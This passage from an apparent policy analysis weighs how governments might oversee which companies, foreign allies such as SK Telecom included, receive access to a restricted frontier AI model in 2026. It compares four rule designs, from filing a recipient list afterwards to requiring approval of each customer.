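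Foreign partners have more to lose from government control over access. The Economist cites a Washington Post report that the government removed some foreign companies from OpenAI's list for GPT-5.6. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that European officials and politicians responded to the June shutdown with new calls for "sovereign AI" under their own control. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball recalled foreign partners telling him they feared the Americans would switch the models off when angry. RUSI adds that countries worried about losing access may turn to Chinese models, as Singapore's national AI programme has done by building on Alibaba's Qwen.

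Requiring notice would not by itself exclude companies from allied countries, and a quick, predictable check might make it easier for a developer to admit them. But a rule that sends the names of foreign companies only to the US government leaves out the governments that know those companies best. South Korea's intelligence service could probably have told Anthropic more about SK Telecom than a US agency could. A developer could notify the company's own government at the same time, although that government might want to protect a national champion.

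### The developer's commercial interest

Some critics think developers restrict their models because it is good for business. According to Fortune, David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to get rules that suit it. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a limit in Fable 5 that is easier to connect to Anthropic's commercial interests. At launch, Anthropic told users when its filters switched a hacking or biology request to a weaker model, but not when they switched a suspected distillation attempt.

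Distillation is also a security concern, so that example does not settle Anthropic's motive. Anthropic's behaviour with Mythos doesn't fit the accusation very well. It asked in April to add 70 partners and announced 150 in June, which a company trying to keep the model scarce would be unlikely to do. Anthropic might still have preferred partners who would become large customers.

If developers do choose partners for commercial reasons, outside scrutiny would be useful. Officials who wanted to detect unfair selection would need the rejected applications as well as a list of new partners, because the list leaves out everyone the developer refused.

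### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to write the rule, on the assumption that a developer files the later list within five working days and that a waiting period ends automatically after ten working days.

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Room for abuse | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List filed afterwards | No delay | One office can hold the full list | Low at first; officials can still press for removals | Officials get all 50 names within days, after SK Telecom has access |
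| Advance notice with a fixed wait | Two weeks for each new group | Several agencies may need the full list | Moderate; an informal objection may work as a veto | Officials can warn Anthropic about SK Telecom first; the other new partners wait too |
| Notice only for foreign or high-risk users | Two weeks for those users, none for others | A shorter list, but a revealing one | Moderate; officials can stretch "high-risk" or single out allies | Officials can warn Anthropic about SK Telecom; most American partners join at once |
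| Approval of each customer | No limit unless the law sets one | Agencies hold every name and may keep their reasons secret | High; officials can refuse rivals, critics or competing users | Officials probably refuse SK Telecom, and perhaps much of the expansion |

A list of recipients filed after access widened would have addressed the complaint that officials waited days for names. It would also have let Anthropic account immediately for everyone who had received Mythos, which one official described as a condition for lifting the June controls. It would not have prevented SK Telecom's brief use of the model.

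The fixed wait would have given officials a chance to raise concerns before SK Telecom got access. Anthropic removed the company promptly when asked, so it would very likely have dropped it after a warning too. The automatic end date, which OpenAI's proposal also includes, is important because it lets the developer proceed even if the agency is slow to respond.

Requiring advance notice only for foreign or high-risk users looks best in this comparison, partly because it happens to fit the one partner known to have caused trouble. It would be less useful against an American company with a compromised contractor, and "high-risk" would need a definition that officials couldn't expand at will. A law could also require developers to file a list of all other users after giving them access.

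Customer approval gives the strongest protection against a dangerous partner, provided officials can recognise one. It also does the most harm if they are slow or biased. Officials opposed 70 new partners in April, so they could plausibly refuse many of the 150.

None of the four designs would have stopped Amazon's researchers from finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable was open to the public, and the government's formal demand on 12 June did not mention the telecoms company. Earlier notice might have made officials more patient with Anthropic when Amazon's warning arrived, but they could still have issued the order.

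### Disagreements about facts and about who should decide

Several of these disputes are factual. Researchers can measure how far rival models lag and how long patches take. A government could record how often it objected to a proposed partner, how long it took to reply and whether its suspicions proved correct. If officials reviewed 500 names in a year and raised a sound objection to one, notice would seem to bring a modest benefit for a modest burden. If they objected to 200 and could justify only a few, Thierer's charge would be hard to answer. The government has published no such figures for 2026.

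Facts cannot settle who should choose the users. OpenAI argues in its proposal that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must determine the rules, but Altman objected when officials used their own judgement about particular customers. These positions are compatible if the government writes general criteria and developers apply them. Hassett's approach would give officials the final decision, because the public is harmed if a company is wrong. Coleman would answer that officials with that power could use it without explaining their decisions.

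The dispute about allies is also partly about authority. American and South Korean officials could agree on how risky SK Telecom was and still disagree about whether Washington should decide which tools protect South Korea's phone network.
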